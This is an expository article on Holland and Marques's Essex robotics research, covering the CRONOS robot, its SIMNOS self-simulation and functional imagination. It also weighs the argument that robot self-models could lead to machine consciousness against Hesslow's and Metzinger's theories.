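# Hugo Gravato Marques and Owen Holland on robot self-models as a route to machine consciousness

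## The Essex project and why it gave a robot a model of itself

Researchers in machine consciousness model features of consciousness in machines or try to build conscious machines. Between about 2003 and 2010, Owen Holland, a roboticist at the University of Essex in England, developed one proposal in this field with several colleagues. They argued that to choose its actions well, a robot needs a model of its own body that interacts with a model of its surroundings, and that this arrangement resembles what some theorists think consciousness depends on. To study the idea, they built CRONOS, a robot with artificial bones and muscles, and SIMNOS, a computer simulation of that robot.

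Holland trained as a production engineer, took a psychology degree in 1969, turned to robotics in 1988 and joined Essex in 2001, according to the notice for *Could We Build a Conscious Robot?*, a talk he gave at NASA in 2006. His doctoral student Hugo Gravato Marques worked on functional imagination, an embodied agent's ability to simulate its own behaviour, predict what it would sense as a result, and act better because of it. Marques finished his Essex thesis, "Architectures for Embodied Imagination", in 2010, according to Ciência Vitae, a Portuguese register of researchers. Marques and Holland's joint papers are mainly about imagination, and most of the argument about consciousness is in papers that Holland wrote alone or with Rod Goodman, Rob Knight and Richard Newcombe.

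In this work, an internal model is a structure inside an agent that the agent can run to predict what would happen in the world. The self-model, which Holland often calls the "internal agent model", is the part that represents the agent's body and its possible movements. The world model is the part that represents the agent's surroundings. A forward model predicts the consequences of a motor command. An agent could have all of these without phenomenal consciousness, or experience, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system.

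Researchers in machine consciousness do not all aim at phenomenal consciousness. David Gamez, in *Progress in machine consciousness* (2008), sorted their work into four kinds, which he numbered MC1 to MC4:

- MC1: machines with the external behaviour associated with consciousness
- MC2: machines with cognitive characteristics associated with consciousness, such as imagination, emotion or an internal model of the body and its environment
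- MC3: machines with an architecture that somebody claims is a cause or correlate of human consciousness
- MC4: machines that really are phenomenally conscious

Success at one kind does not guarantee success at another. A large lookup table could in principle generate the behaviour in MC1. Gamez notes that a program can simulate fear without being afraid, just as it can model the price of gold without containing gold. He was one of Holland's doctoral students, so his account of the Essex work is well informed but comes from inside the project.

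### From Craik's small-scale model to a self-model

Holland took the idea of an internal model from the British psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) described the power to predict events as one of the most fundamental properties of thought. Prediction lets people design a bridge with a margin of safety instead of building one haphazardly and waiting to see whether it collapses. Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions in its head can try out alternatives, choose the best and react to situations before they arise. The model need not look like what it represents. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines oscillations of different frequencies so that its output follows the water level at a given place.

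In Craik's phrase, a single model covers both external reality and the organism's own actions. Holland's *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* (2007) separates the two, suggesting that possible actions might be best represented as interactions between a model of reality and a model of the agent. The reasoning is easiest to follow in Holland's slides *Computation, cognition, and control*, which date from about the time the CRONOS project began.

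The slides start with an agent that has a body and a task in a world that is complex, changeable, and sometimes novel and hostile. Nobody can program the agent in advance for every contingency, and it cannot learn the result of every action in every contingency. Holland thought it could "maybe" learn enough to predict the consequences of actions, including ones it has never tried, then evaluate those consequences and choose a relatively good action. It might predict them directly, "somehow", or by simulating its actions in the world, and Holland pursued simulation.

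The simulation must include both the body and the world, because an embodied agent can change the world only through its body, and the world can help or hinder the task only by affecting that body. One model could in principle cover both, but the body is always present, changes slowly if at all, and usually moves because the agent has commanded it to, whereas the world is available only locally and may contain unknown objects in unknown places. This difference is the main reason given in the slides for considering a separate model of the body, coupled to models of everything else. Holland added some evidence that brains model the body. Feedback is too slow to guide rapid movements, and neuroscientists had proposed that the brain uses forward models to predict what a correctly executed movement should feel like. A patient born without arms also had phantom limbs from an early age, which suggests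 that parts of the body model may be innate.

Engineers had long used internal models in controllers. The roboticist Alan Winfield (2014) points out in *Robots with Internal Models* that such controllers typically model only the machine under control and a few outside disturbances, while a simulation of the kind Holland wanted also models the machine's environment.

The argument makes a good case that a self-model is useful, but a weaker one that an agent cannot do without it. Holland asserted that purely reactive mechanisms cannot match the results of the higher, model-based control found in humans. But in the same slides he described a group of robots with three reflexes (turn away from walls and other robots, back off when pushing more than three objects, otherwise go straight ahead) and asked what further cognitive abilities they would need to gather every object into a single pile. The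 example comes under the question of whether a task can really be "representation hungry", so Holland clearly knew that simple rules can achieve more than one expects. His test for simulation was accordingly modest, requiring only that the agent do better than it would without simulating, after accounting for the time and energy simulation takes.

Simulation only predicts what will probably happen if the agent performs an action. If the predicted outcome is the goal itself, search and simulation are enough. But if the agent has to judge how far an outcome would advance its task, it also needs ways to evaluate outcomes, store them and retrieve them for comparison. Holland described this case, in capitals, as "much more complex".

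### A first experiment with a simulated Khepera

The first robot in this line of work was much simpler than CRONOS. In the talk abstract *(Autonomous robots) +(Dynamic environment) +(Intelligent control) =Consciousness?*, Holland and Goodman proposed starting with a simple robot in a simple environment and then making the environment more and more challenging. They would improve the robot's ability to build and use models so that it could keep up, and monitor its internal operations for anything characteristic of consciousness. They thought the decisive stage would come when the robot's world model split into two linked models, one of the world and one of the robot.

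Holland and Goodman's main paper, *Robots with internal models* (2003), opens with the words "We are engineers". In it, they admitted considerable ignorance of consciousness studies and declined to define consciousness precisely, but claimed to know more about control systems than most philosophers do. Their experiment, which Gamez describes in detail, used a simulated Khepera, a small wheeled robot common in research laboratories. They programmed it to follow walls and avoid obstacles, then let it move around.

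As the robot moved, software sampled its rangefinder readings and motor output at regular intervals. While a robot follows a wall, its speed and its distance from the wall stay roughly constant, so many successive samples are nearly alike. An algorithm by Linåker and Niklasson, the Adaptive Resource-Allocating Vector Quantizer, clustered the samples as they came in into a small number of stable and distinct combinations of sensor readings and motor output, which its inventors call "concepts". One concept might be "wall close on the right, driving straight ahead". A long journey is then reduced to a list of concept labels, each with a count of how many times it repeats.

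Each concept holds both the rangefinder readings and the robot's movement, so Holland and Goodman could use the list of concepts to draw a map of the environment as the robot had stored it. They plotted the movements step by step and added the range readings at each point. Linåker and Niklasson call this inversion.

Holland and Goodman then found that the stored model could control the robot accurately, process novel or incomplete data, detect anomalies and inform decisions. They did not claim that the robot was conscious, and Gamez counts the experiment as MC2. The experiment is decent evidence that a very simple system can build a usable internal model and that researchers can read that model from outside. It is weaker evidence about self-models, because each concept combines a feature of the surroundings with a movement of the robot, so nothing in Gamez's description corresponds to a separate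 model of the robot's body. The split into two models remained a hypothesis.

### CRONOS and SIMNOS

The larger attempt began on 1 April 2004 and was to last three years. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded it with £493,290 from its Adventure Fund, a scheme for risky research that supported 13 of almost 700 applications, according to Industrial Robot's *Ground-breaking research to develop “conscious” robot* (2004). Holland led the work at Essex, where his team included Knight, Newcombe and Gamez. The psychologist Tom Troscianko led a group at the University of Bristol that developed the visual system. The team planned to put a robot in a complex environment where it would have to imagine itself trying various actions before choosing the best. Computers would display what was happening in its "brain" so that the scientists could search for signs of consciousness.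 Holland warned at the outset of "quite a high risk of failure".

The team first had to decide what body the robot should have. In *The Anthropomimetic Principle*, Holland and Knight (2006) started from the view, drawn partly from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, that a key component of consciousness is an integrated internal model of the self, covering the body and how the agent controls it. "For want of any better information", they chose a humanlike body, because human consciousness is the only kind about which anyone has reliable information. That is a sensible starting point for an engineer, but it gives no reason to think that a different body would fail.

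Existing humanoid robots did not meet the requirement because most were conventional machines inside a human outline. Holland and Knight therefore proposed a robot that copies the bones, joints, muscles and tendons of the human body as well as its outward form, which they called anthropomimetic. They moulded the bones of their robot, CRONOS, by hand from a plastic that softens at 60 degrees Celsius. For muscles they used motors from electric screwdrivers, which wind in kite line attached to elastic cord. CRONOS had a torso, head and arms, with a single central eye to simplify image processing.

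This body behaves very differently from a stiff one. If someone pushes an arm down, the elbow flexes, the shoulder moves and the spine bends and twists. When the robot moves one joint, the loads spread through the whole skeleton. If it repeats a movement with a weight in its hand, the hand follows a different path and stops in a different place. Holland and Knight concluded that a controller that only reacts to errors was unlikely to succeed, and that for almost any movement the controller would have to predict the load and cancel its effects in advance. A forward model can make such predictions, so the robot's body gave it a practical need to predict its own behaviour, apart from any theory of consciousness. The body also made the robot very hard to control, and in 2006 Holland and Knight wrote that they were no closer to solving these problems than at the start.

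In his Essex thesis, *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines*, Gamez (2008) describes how Holland, Knight and Newcombe built the self-model, SIMNOS, in PhysX, software that calculates the motion of rigid bodies. They gave each part the appropriate size and mass but simplified the shapes, using cylinders instead of detailed bones. Springs attached at matching points on the skeleton represented the 41 muscles. In a test, the simulation ran in approximately real time with 300 other objects in the scene, and Gamez found its quality of movement similar to the real robot's. Speed matters because a robot that tries out actions in simulation has to finish before it is too late to act.

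The two robots were to work together in a loop. As CRONOS looked around, a standard robotics technique called simultaneous localisation and mapping would extract the layout of the surroundings and the robot's movements within them from the camera images. This information would continually update SIMNOS and its virtual world. The system would then take SIMNOS offline, use it to try out potential actions, and have CRONOS perform the one selected.

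Gamez wrote about most of this loop in the future tense. The common interface for the two robots was not ready in time for his thesis, and he used SIMNOS alone, with his own neural network controlling its eye movements. The project officially ended in 2007. Holland told the journalist Christine Evans-Pughe that building the infrastructure had taken most of the time, and that a year after the official end the team had "only just reached" the stage of letting the robot loose (*I think, therefore…*, 2009). He hoped to see what the robot did and what it preferred doing.

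The robot also differed from the project's aim in how it got its self-model. Holland and Knight described the central idea as a robot that could develop a self-model, but engineers wrote SIMNOS and gave it to the robot. This hardly matters for testing whether a self-model helps in choosing actions, but it seems to matter a good deal for a claim that the robot has come to represent itself.

Gamez placed the project as a whole under MC2, MC3 and MC4. He attributed two claims to Holland. He filed the first, that internal models play an important role in human conscious states, under MC2, and the second, that they may be a cause or correlate of human consciousness, under MC4. As Gamez worded his categories, the second claim belongs under MC3. It leads to MC4 only if we also assume that a machine with the right architecture will have experiences, and Gamez noted that simulating a "conscious" architecture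 may not be enough for that.

### ECCEROBOT and the turn to movement

In his next project, ECCEROBOT ("embodied cognition in a compliantly engineered robot"), Holland continued developing the type of body introduced with CRONOS but largely set consciousness aside. The project ran for three years from 2009 with €3 million from the European Union. The partners were the Technical University of Munich, the universities of Zurich and Belgrade, and Knight's new company, The Robot Studio. Evans-Pughe reported that the team would again use physics-based internal models but would concentrate on predicting and controlling movement precisely. Holland intended to return to machine consciousness afterwards with the improved technology. Marques, who had continued the work on imagination at Essex, joined the project as a postdoctoral researcher in Zurich.

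*Toward Anthropomimetic Robotics* (Wittmeier, Alessandro and colleagues, 2013), whose authors include Marques and Holland, summarizes the results. The consortium built four torsos, the first a refurbished CRONOS with 44 actuators, and developed six approaches to controlling them, which it evaluated in simulation or on small test rigs. Wittmeier and colleagues judged that they had "barely exploited the potential" of the design. They mentioned that the new simulator could make it possible to use a real-time simulation as an internal model, the role intended for SIMNOS.

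Marques went on to study how reflexes organise themselves in robots with muscles and tendons, and later how mice learn coordinated walking. In a short video that Conscious Entities' *Building consciousness* (2017) discusses, Holland was still urging engineers to build a conscious robot around an internal model of the world, and he predicted that anyone then under thirty would meet one.

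## Functional imagination: trying out actions in simulation

Marques worked on the part of the Essex plan in which the robot tries out actions on its self-model before it moves. Marques, Holland and Newcombe (2008) named this ability functional imagination in *A Modelling Framework for Functional Imagination*. They defined it as the mechanism that lets an artificial agent with a body "simulate its own behaviours, predict their sensory-based consequences and extract behavioural benefit". By behavioural benefit they meant a gain in reward or utility from using the internal simulation. Rockel (2015) quotes the definition in full in *Probabilistic Online Prediction of Robot Action Results based on Physics Simulation*.

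### What the definition includes

Philosophers usually mean something much wider by imagination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) describes imagining as representing something without aiming at how things actually and presently are, which covers other times, unreal possibilities and other people's points of view. Someone who pictures ancient Rome is imagining in this sense but not in the Essex sense, because the picture doesn't include that person's own behaviour. A chess program doesn't imagine in the Essex sense either. It plays better by trying out its own moves, but it has no body, and it predicts board positions rather than anything it would sense.

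Functional imagination also differs from mental imagery. In *An anthropomimetic robot with imagination*, Marques, Knight and colleagues (2008) described imagery as the pseudo-sensory experience people have when they remember a scene, invent one or picture a future action. Imagery need not involve an action, as when a face comes to mind. The definition of functional imagination requires predictions in sensory terms but does not mention experience, and a machine could produce such predictions whether or not it experienced anything.

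Daydreaming is harder to separate from functional imagination. A runner who daydreams about winning a race simulates their own running and may picture the finishing line. This fits the definition except for the benefit, which is missing only if the daydream never affects how the runner acts. If the runner notices while daydreaming that they should start the final sprint earlier, and later wins that way, the daydream seems to qualify. The definition therefore depends on what a simulation does for the agent, so one of two identical simulations could qualify while the other does not. That suits engineers, who can measure reward, but they can't establish that a robot has functional imagination just by inspecting its software. They have to compare how well the robot does with and without the simulation.

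The definition is loosest around simple controllers that predict. A robot might turn away from walls by reflex and predict its next rangefinder reading from the command it has just sent, so that it can filter out sensor noise. A generous reading of the definition would include this robot, because it predicts a sensory consequence of its own behaviour and works better for doing so. But the robot is already carrying out the command and has no alternatives to evaluate, so it is not trying anything out. Marques and colleagues supplied the missing condition in their talk abstract, where they wrote that imagination always refers to something that is not really there, and that its use lies in evaluating possible interactions between self and world in order to select better actions.

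In the framework paper, Marques and colleagues also identified five key components of an architecture for functional imagination, which they claimed "may be both necessary and sufficient". If so, every system with all five components has functional imagination, and no other system does. The University of Sussex's repository holds only the paper's abstract, which does not name the five.

Necessity and sufficiency would need different tests. Researchers could test necessity by removing one of the five components at a time and checking whether the benefit disappears, though this would show only that the particular architecture needs the component. Testing sufficiency would mean building a system from only those five components. The paper's testing scenario used nested physics-based models, in which one simulated robot contains another as its internal model. This is convenient because the outer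 robot cannot break. But if the same software runs both simulations, the inner robot's predictions will be unrealistically good, so the setup is a better test of how the parts work together than of whether the robot can predict the real world.

### Hesslow's theory of thought as simulation

The mechanism owes a good deal to Germund Hesslow, a neuroscientist at Lund University in Sweden, who has argued since the 1990s that thinking is simulated interaction with the environment. In *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, Hesslow (2012) based the theory on three assumptions. The brain can begin an action and suppress it before the muscles move. It can also activate its own sensory areas, much as the outside world does in perception. Finally, even a suppressed action can activate the sensory areas as its probable consequences would, which Hesslow calls anticipation.

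Suppose an animal in situation S1 usually makes response R1, and this usually leads to situation S2. Inside the brain, S1 causes sensory activity s1, and R1 starts out as preparatory activity r1. After enough repetitions, r1 in the presence of s1 comes to elicit s2, the sensory activity that S2 would have caused. The animal can now suppress R1 and still get s2. Because s2 also acts as a stimulus, it can set off the preparation of a second response, r2, which elicits s3, and so on. The animal can therefore test a course of action without moving.

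Hesslow reviewed much evidence for the first two assumptions. In a 1977 study, people who imagined hand movements and people who made them both showed increased activity in the front of the frontal lobes, but only those who moved activated the primary motor cortex. Imagining flashes of light increased activity in the visual cortex, and imagining a touch on the arm increased activity in the area that receives signals from the arm. Hesslow acknowledged, however, that there was little direct evidence for anticipation, and he relied on indirect findings. In one experiment, people had to predict how far a glass of water could tilt before it spilled, and they did better when they imagined moving the glass themselves.

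The Essex group departed from Hesslow on anticipation. Marques and colleagues treated the association between an action and its results as one way to produce the right sensory activity from an imagined motor command. Any suitable forward model could do this, and the Essex group used SIMNOS, a physics simulation. The difference matters most for actions the robot has never performed. A physics simulation can predict those as readily as familiar ones, provided its description of the body and the objects is accurate. A system that has only learned associations must piece a prediction together from similar experiences. Hesslow thinks people can imagine a great deal this way. He has never flown an aeroplane, but he can imagine flying one because he has sat in front of instrument panels, pulled levers and looked out of aeroplane windows.

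Hesslow did not regard the forward model as an improvement. He cited Holland and Goodman's work on consciousness as an example of the reliance on internal models that his own theory avoids. He granted that an internal model might just be a pattern of connection strengths that gives the right outputs, in which case his associations would explain how a brain builds one. But he objected that the term seems to explain more than it does, like the doctor's claim in an old joke that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", or sleep-inducing power. This criticism has some force against theories of the brain, but much less against SIMNOS, because the engineers could specify every part of it and how it produced its predictions.

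The other disagreement is about where the simulation happens. Hesslow considers it essential that simulation uses the same neural mechanisms that normally move the body and perceive the world, with no separate simulator. CRONOS used the same sensory system to judge real and imagined scenes, but a separate program worked out the movements. According to Conscious Robots' *Nokia Workshop on Machine Consciousness Proceedings* (2008), Hesslow chaired the session in Helsinki in which the Essex team presented the robot.

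### CRONOS knocks over an object

The task in Helsinki was for CRONOS to knock down an object standing on a table. That would be easy for an ordinary factory arm, but CRONOS had 42 degrees of freedom (independent ways in which its joints could move) and elastic muscles that made the path of its hand hard to predict. The robot could have flailed at the table until something worked. Instead, as Marques and colleagues describe it, it went through the following steps:

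1. The system sent a possible action to SIMNOS instead of to the real robot.
2. SIMNOS moved inside a physics-based model of the surroundings, which calculated what would happen if it touched anything.
3. Software rendered SIMNOS and its surroundings as images, so that the result was available in the form in which the robot receives visual information.
4. The robot's sensory system evaluated the result.
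5. Once the search had turned up a suitable action, CRONOS performed it with its real body.

A physics program already has the position of every object, so it could be used to detect that one had fallen over without the third step, rendering. Winfield's design in *Robots with internal models* works this way, passing changes of position and any collisions straight from the simulator to the part that evaluates actions. Rendering takes more computing, but it makes the predicted consequences "sensory-based", as the definition requires. It also lets the robot use the same visual test on the imagined table and afterwards on the real one. Engineers still separate predicting an image from evaluating it. In *ChronoDreamer* (2025), a trained model predicts what a robot's camera would show after an action, and before the robot moves, a vision-language model assesses whether a collision is likely.

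To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose the visual system scores each simulated movement by how far it tilts the object, from 0 degrees (upright) to 90 (lying flat), and accepts any score above 80.

| Candidate movement | What happens in the simulation | Score (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach forward | The hand stops short of the object | 0 |
| Slow sweep | The hand pushes the object along the table | 5 |
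| Fast sweep | The hand knocks the object over | 90 |

The robot rejects the first two movements and performs the fast sweep. Suppose that knocking the object over earns 10 points and each failed real movement loses 2. A robot that tried the three movements for real, in the same order, would finish with 6 points. If each of the three simulations deducts half a point, the robot that simulates first finishes with 8.5, a behavioural benefit of 2.5. If each simulation deducts 1.5 points, it finishes with 5.5 and would have done better to try the movements for real. On the Essex definition, it would then have simulated its behaviour without functional imagination.

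Accuracy matters as well as the penalty for simulating. Suppose the penalty is again half a point, but the fast sweep sometimes fails on the real table and the imagining robot gets only one real attempt. The sweep then has to succeed about 79% of the time for that robot to do better, on average, than the robot that tries everything.

The Essex team's abstract gives no number of trials, success rate or comparison with trial and error. They claimed to have "successfully implemented a model of functional imagination" on a robot whose structure approached human complexity. The experiment is good evidence that the whole loop can run on such a body, which was far from obvious given how hard CRONOS was to control. It is weak evidence of how much the robot gained, although the definition of functional imagination requires a gain. The task also didn't need a precise simulation. Many different sweeps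 of an arm will knock an object over, so the robot could pick a movement that worked even if the simulation was wrong about the exact path of the hand. Grasping the object would have been a much harder test. Marques and Holland also used both CRONOS and SIMNOS in the work behind their journal paper *Architectures for Functional Imagination*.

Rockel later adopted the Essex definition and made the comparison it calls for in his thesis. He hypothesized that a robot that predicts the results of its actions by physics simulation works more efficiently than a comparable robot that does not, and three experiments in a mock restaurant supported this. In a related test, described in *Integrating Physics-Based Prediction with Semantic Plan Execution Monitoring*, Rockel, Konečný and colleagues (2015) had a simulated waiter robot carry a pepper mill on a tray for about five hours at each of two speed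 settings. The mill toppled 413 times at the fast setting and 90 times at the slow one. The robot can use results like these to choose a speed before it sets off.

CRONOS did not learn its self-model but was given it by engineers. This is the experiment's main limitation for the larger argument about self-models, because the result is no evidence that a robot would develop one out of a need to choose actions well. Winfield describes an earlier, simpler case in which a robot did learn. A four-legged robot built by Bongard and colleagues in 2006 learned the shape of its body and relearned it after damage, though it had no model of its surroundings. Winfield also suggests that a robot like CRONOS might use feedback from its real actions to calibrate its model. That would be a modest form of learning, since the engineers would still have decided what the model contained.

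Calibration would have been useful, because simulated motors and sensors always behave more predictably than real ones, a difference roboticists call the reality gap. Speed was another difficulty. SIMNOS ran in roughly real time, but Winfield reports that the internal model of its successor in the ECCEROBOT project ran at about a quarter of real time on a workstation. At that rate a robot needs eight seconds to imagine a two-second movement and 24 seconds to compare three such movements. This delay is acceptable when the robot is dealing with a stationary object, but too long for a moving one such as a rolling ball.

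### Malfunctions and memories

In the framework paper, Marques and colleagues also claimed to show that malfunctions in such an architecture may produce effects "reminiscent" of certain human pathologies. They did not name the pathologies in the abstract, but two possible malfunctions are easy to imagine. If the system failed to hold back the commands meant for SIMNOS, CRONOS would act out whatever it was imagining. If the system treated a rendered image as a camera image, it would register the object as fallen while the object was still standing.

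Some patients in Hesslow's review had symptoms that resemble these two failures. One, with damage to the parietal cortex on both sides of the brain, made hand movements when asked only to imagine them, and was unaware of doing so. Some people paralysed on one side after brain damage apparently feel their arm move when they try to move it, even though it doesn't. Hesslow used these cases to support his own theory. Almost any system that can switch between simulating and acting can get stuck in the wrong mode, so the resemblance is weak evidence that brains are organised like the Essex architecture. The evidence would be stronger if the architecture predicted a pattern of symptoms that doctors had not yet noticed, and they then found it.

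A year after the CRONOS talk, Marques and his supervisor, Holland, turned to episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own past. Psychologists had studied it for more than thirty years but had only recently linked it closely to imagination. The two are linked because remembering an event partly means reconstructing it, rather than playing back a recording. *Functional Embodied Imagination and Episodic Memory* considers how Marques and Holland's architectures for imagination might be extended to provide a form of episodic memory.

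A robot that can already simulate its body in a scene would not have to store a complete record of everything it saw. It could store the starting situation and the commands it sent, then rerun the simulation when it needed to remember the event. But the result would be only as accurate as the simulation, and the robot would need to mark the event as one that had happened, since an imagined sweep of the arm and a remembered one could look exactly the same. It would also have to decide which events to keep.

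## From a self-model to consciousness: the argument, its hedges and its critics

Functional imagination does not require experience, so Holland needed a further argument to connect a robot's self-model with consciousness. He started from a resemblance: two theories of human consciousness involve the same pair of models, one of the self and one of the world, that he wanted to give a robot. The argument has four steps:

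1. An agent with a complex mission in a changing, partly unknown and hostile environment probably needs separate but interacting models of its body and of the world. Holland (2004) reached this conclusion in *The Future of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*.
2. The presence and interaction of these models "may also underlie the production of consciousness". Holland wrote this in his slides, where he drew on Metzinger and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio.
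3. The agent's model of itself might be transparent, which is Metzinger's term for a representation that its owner cannot recognise as a representation and so takes for reality. Holland suggested this in *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness*.
4. The self-model might therefore offer "a useful analogue of a conscious entity", as Holland put it in the same 2007 paper.

The conclusion is modest and concerns the self-model rather than the whole robot. An analogue of a conscious entity need not be conscious, just as engineers can learn a lot from a scale model of an aircraft that cannot fly.

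The argument is weakest where it moves from control to consciousness. For this step, Holland relied on what he called "intriguing parallels" with findings about consciousness. Engineers and consciousness theorists arrived at the same two models, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the models matter than it would be if they had worked independently. Holland's slides cite Metzinger for the idea that animals simulate their actions, and both men used phantom limbs as evidence that the brain models the body. Holland also started from a remark by the biologist Richard Dawkins, who suggested in 1976 that consciousness may arise when the brain's simulation of the world becomes so complete that it has to include a model of itself. Holland instead proposed "a model of the whole machine", which includes the body.

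### The stronger claim: the self-model is what is conscious

Holland sometimes went much further than an analogue. In their early talk, Holland and Goodman speculated that the robot's self-model would be a conscious entity. In his slides, Holland extended this to people, saying that in humans, and perhaps some animals, the internal agent model is conscious, "not the agent itself". Holland, Knight and Newcombe developed the idea in a 2007 chapter, "The Role of the Self Process in Embodied Machine Consciousness". In *Assessing Artificial Consciousness*, Aleksander, Awret and colleagues (2008) summarised the chapter's view as being that consciousness is an emergent property of the agent's representations of itself, and that the represented agent interacts with the represented environment, is conscious of it, and takes it to be the real environment.

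The slides sketch how this would work when a person reaches for a cup. Parts of the brain outside the self-model control the arm and update the self-model as the arm moves, but the self-model then attributes the movement to its own agency. The person experiences the combined effect on the self-model of its own activity, updates about the body, and changes in the world model coupled to it. Holland thought the peculiarities of consciousness were what one should expect of such a system.

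One such peculiarity appears in a 1985 experiment by Benjamin Libet, which Rushby and Sanchez (2018) describe in *Technology and Consciousness*. Libet asked people to press a button whenever they chose and to note when they made the decision. Their brain activity rose about 300 milliseconds before the time they reported. Such a delay is unsurprising if the self-model registers an action only after other systems have begun it. But this only weakly supports Holland's view, because any theory on which unconscious processes start our actions also predicts the delay.

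### What Metzinger and Damasio require

Metzinger asks what properties a representation must have for its content to become part of conscious experience. Metzinger (2005), in *Précis*, gave three conditions for the simplest form of consciousness:

- Globality: many of the system's capacities, such as attention and the control of action, can use the information at the same time, and the information belongs to a single model of the world.
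- Presentationality: the system represents what it experiences as happening now.
- Transparency: the system cannot recognise its model as a model, because its attention cannot reach the earlier stages of processing that produced it.

A person looking at a cup sees a cup and has no access to the visual processing that produces the experience. A system that met only these three conditions would experience a world frozen in a single moment, with no self in it.

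To experience itself as someone, the system also needs a phenomenal self-model. Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, defined this as the part of a system's model of itself that currently belongs to its global model of the world. Other parts of the self-model can be active and useful while unconscious. Metzinger illustrates the idea with an experiment by the neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran, whose patient Philip had a phantom left arm that felt paralysed. Philip put his right hand into a mirror box, so that its reflection appeared where his left hand would have been, and tried to move both hands together. This made the phantom seem to move. On Metzinger's account, the reflection changed what Philip felt by changing his self-model.

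Metzinger claims that if a system already meets all the other conditions for experience, adding a transparent self-model necessarily produces a phenomenal self, the experience of being someone. This gives Holland only limited support, because on this view a transparent self-model gives a conscious system a sense of self but does not by itself make an unconscious system conscious.

Metzinger also rejects something close to Holland's stronger claim. He thinks selves do not exist. Organisms exist, and some have conscious self-models, but those models "certainly are not selves". In his view, a person is a system that constantly confuses itself with the content of its self-model. Metzinger allows that "in a certain metaphorical sense" you are that content, whereas Holland seems to have meant literally that the model itself has the experience. Holland was wise to draw parallels with only "some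 aspects" of Metzinger's theory in *Control and Consciousness in the Animal and the Machine* (2008).

In Damasio's account, the brain continuously maps the body's condition, and consciousness begins when the brain also represents what an object is doing to that body. Conscious Robots' *Damasio Consciousness Model* uses the example of a hand touching a hot coffee cup. A model of the body registers the sight of the cup and the burn. A second-order model represents the body, the hand and the cup together, as if from outside. Because the two models agree from moment to moment, the brain recognises the body as its own and achieves what Damasio calls core consciousness.

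The Essex design is partly like this, since SIMNOS could represent an arm, an object and the collision between them. But it modelled bones and muscles, and no internal condition, such as temperature or hunger, that CRONOS had to keep within limits to survive. Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist whose chapter Aleksander and colleagues also reviewed, thinks this kind of difference is crucial. Organisms build and maintain themselves, unlike robots, which people build, and Ziemke argues that the way an organism constructs itself shapes its sense of self.

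### Could SIMNOS be transparent to CRONOS?

*Being No One*, Metzinger's main book on the subject, has a longer list of conditions, and Holland copied eleven of them into his slides. One is offline activation, the ability to run a model detached from current input, which is what functional imagination consists of. CRONOS with SIMNOS does well on that condition and less well on most of the others that matter here:

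| Condition | Does CRONOS with SIMNOS meet it? |
|---|---|
| Offline activation | Yes. SIMNOS tried out actions while CRONOS stayed still. |
| Globality | Partly. The visual system and the selection of actions used the results, but the robot had few other capacities that could have. |
| Presentationality | Probably not. The team planned to keep SIMNOS up to date, but current data is not the same as representing something as happening now. |
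| A coherent model of the whole system | Partly. SIMNOS covered the body and its movements, but not the robot's own perceiving and deciding. |
| Transparency | Only in a trivial sense. |

SIMNOS was transparent to CRONOS in a trivial sense, because CRONOS could not recognise anything as a model. The same is true of a thermostat. Metzinger's condition is more demanding. It concerns a system that can attend to its own states but still cannot find the processing behind them. CRONOS could not attend to its own states, so the condition did not apply to it.

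The way the robot used SIMNOS creates another difficulty. In the experiment with the object on the table, the robot used SIMNOS to simulate possible movements, so it had to keep the simulated scene separate from the real one. Metzinger calls a representation of a mere possibility a simulation, and people usually know when they are imagining something. A simulation used this way therefore corresponds to ordinary imagination and is a poor candidate for a transparent self-model.

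Holland's best answer is that consultation was only part of the plan. His slides require both models to follow changes in the robot and its surroundings all the time, "whether planning is currently taking place or not". Suppose that every decision CRONOS made depended on these continually updated models, and that the robot had no other access to its body or the world. If it could also examine its own states, but found only an arm and a table and never the software representing them, the self-model would be transparent in a more interesting sense. But Bryson (2009) points out that computer programs can have perfect access to their internal states, down to the line of code they are executing. Metzinger attributes the experience of selfhood to a lack of information, so engineers would have to give the robot the ability to introspect and then deliberately limit what it could find.

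Metzinger would be alarmed if they succeeded. He argues that conscious suffering requires a self-model of this kind, because a system without one can't experience its failures and conflicts as its own. He therefore wanted serious academic research to "ban all attempts to create (or even risk the creation of)" artificial phenomenal self-models. Holland said at the start of his slides that he would cover how to build a conscious machine and "Why we shouldn't even try". He ended them with this passage from Metzinger, then went ahead with the project.

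### How strongly the authors put it

The published claims about machine consciousness are cautious. In *Robots with internal models* (2003), Holland and Goodman said they would like to build a conscious machine but might be starting from "considerable ignorance" about consciousness. In his 2004 chapter, Holland speculated that internal models might lead to machine consciousness "in the long run". In the slides, he answered "I don't know" to the question of how anyone would know whether the robot was conscious.

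At NASA in 2006, Holland said only that a self-model "may well support some consciousness-related phenomena". He also wondered whether a robot without language or contact with people or other robots could have a consciousness that humans could understand. The phrase "useful analogue" followed in 2007. His chapter with Knight and Newcombe, published the same year, did not claim that CRONOS was conscious, although its reviewer took it to suggest that a more complete version "might well get there".

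Marques was first author of one of these hedged statements, the abstract for the 2008 workshop in Helsinki, written with Knight, Newcombe and Holland. Its title is a question, "An anthropomimetic robot with imagination: one step closer to machine consciousness?" The first sentence mentions Metzinger and Damasio, but most of the abstract is about what a self-model can do for a robot. Marques and colleagues end by saying that "It may now be possible" to use CRONOS to develop its self-model further, in directions relevant to machine consciousness. This claim is about what researchers could study next, and it commits Marques to very little. He did not co-write the 2003 paper, the 2007 paper or the chapter that describes the represented self as conscious.

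In 2009 Holland told Evans-Pughe that the team had not met any insurmountable obstacles, but that once CRONOS was moving around freely and SIMNOS was running reliably, they would face "another mountain of engineering work" on "SIMNOS' internal ideas of itself". The stronger claim depends most on those ideas, because a simulated skeleton that doesn't represent itself as perceiving or acting can't take its surroundings to be anything, including real.

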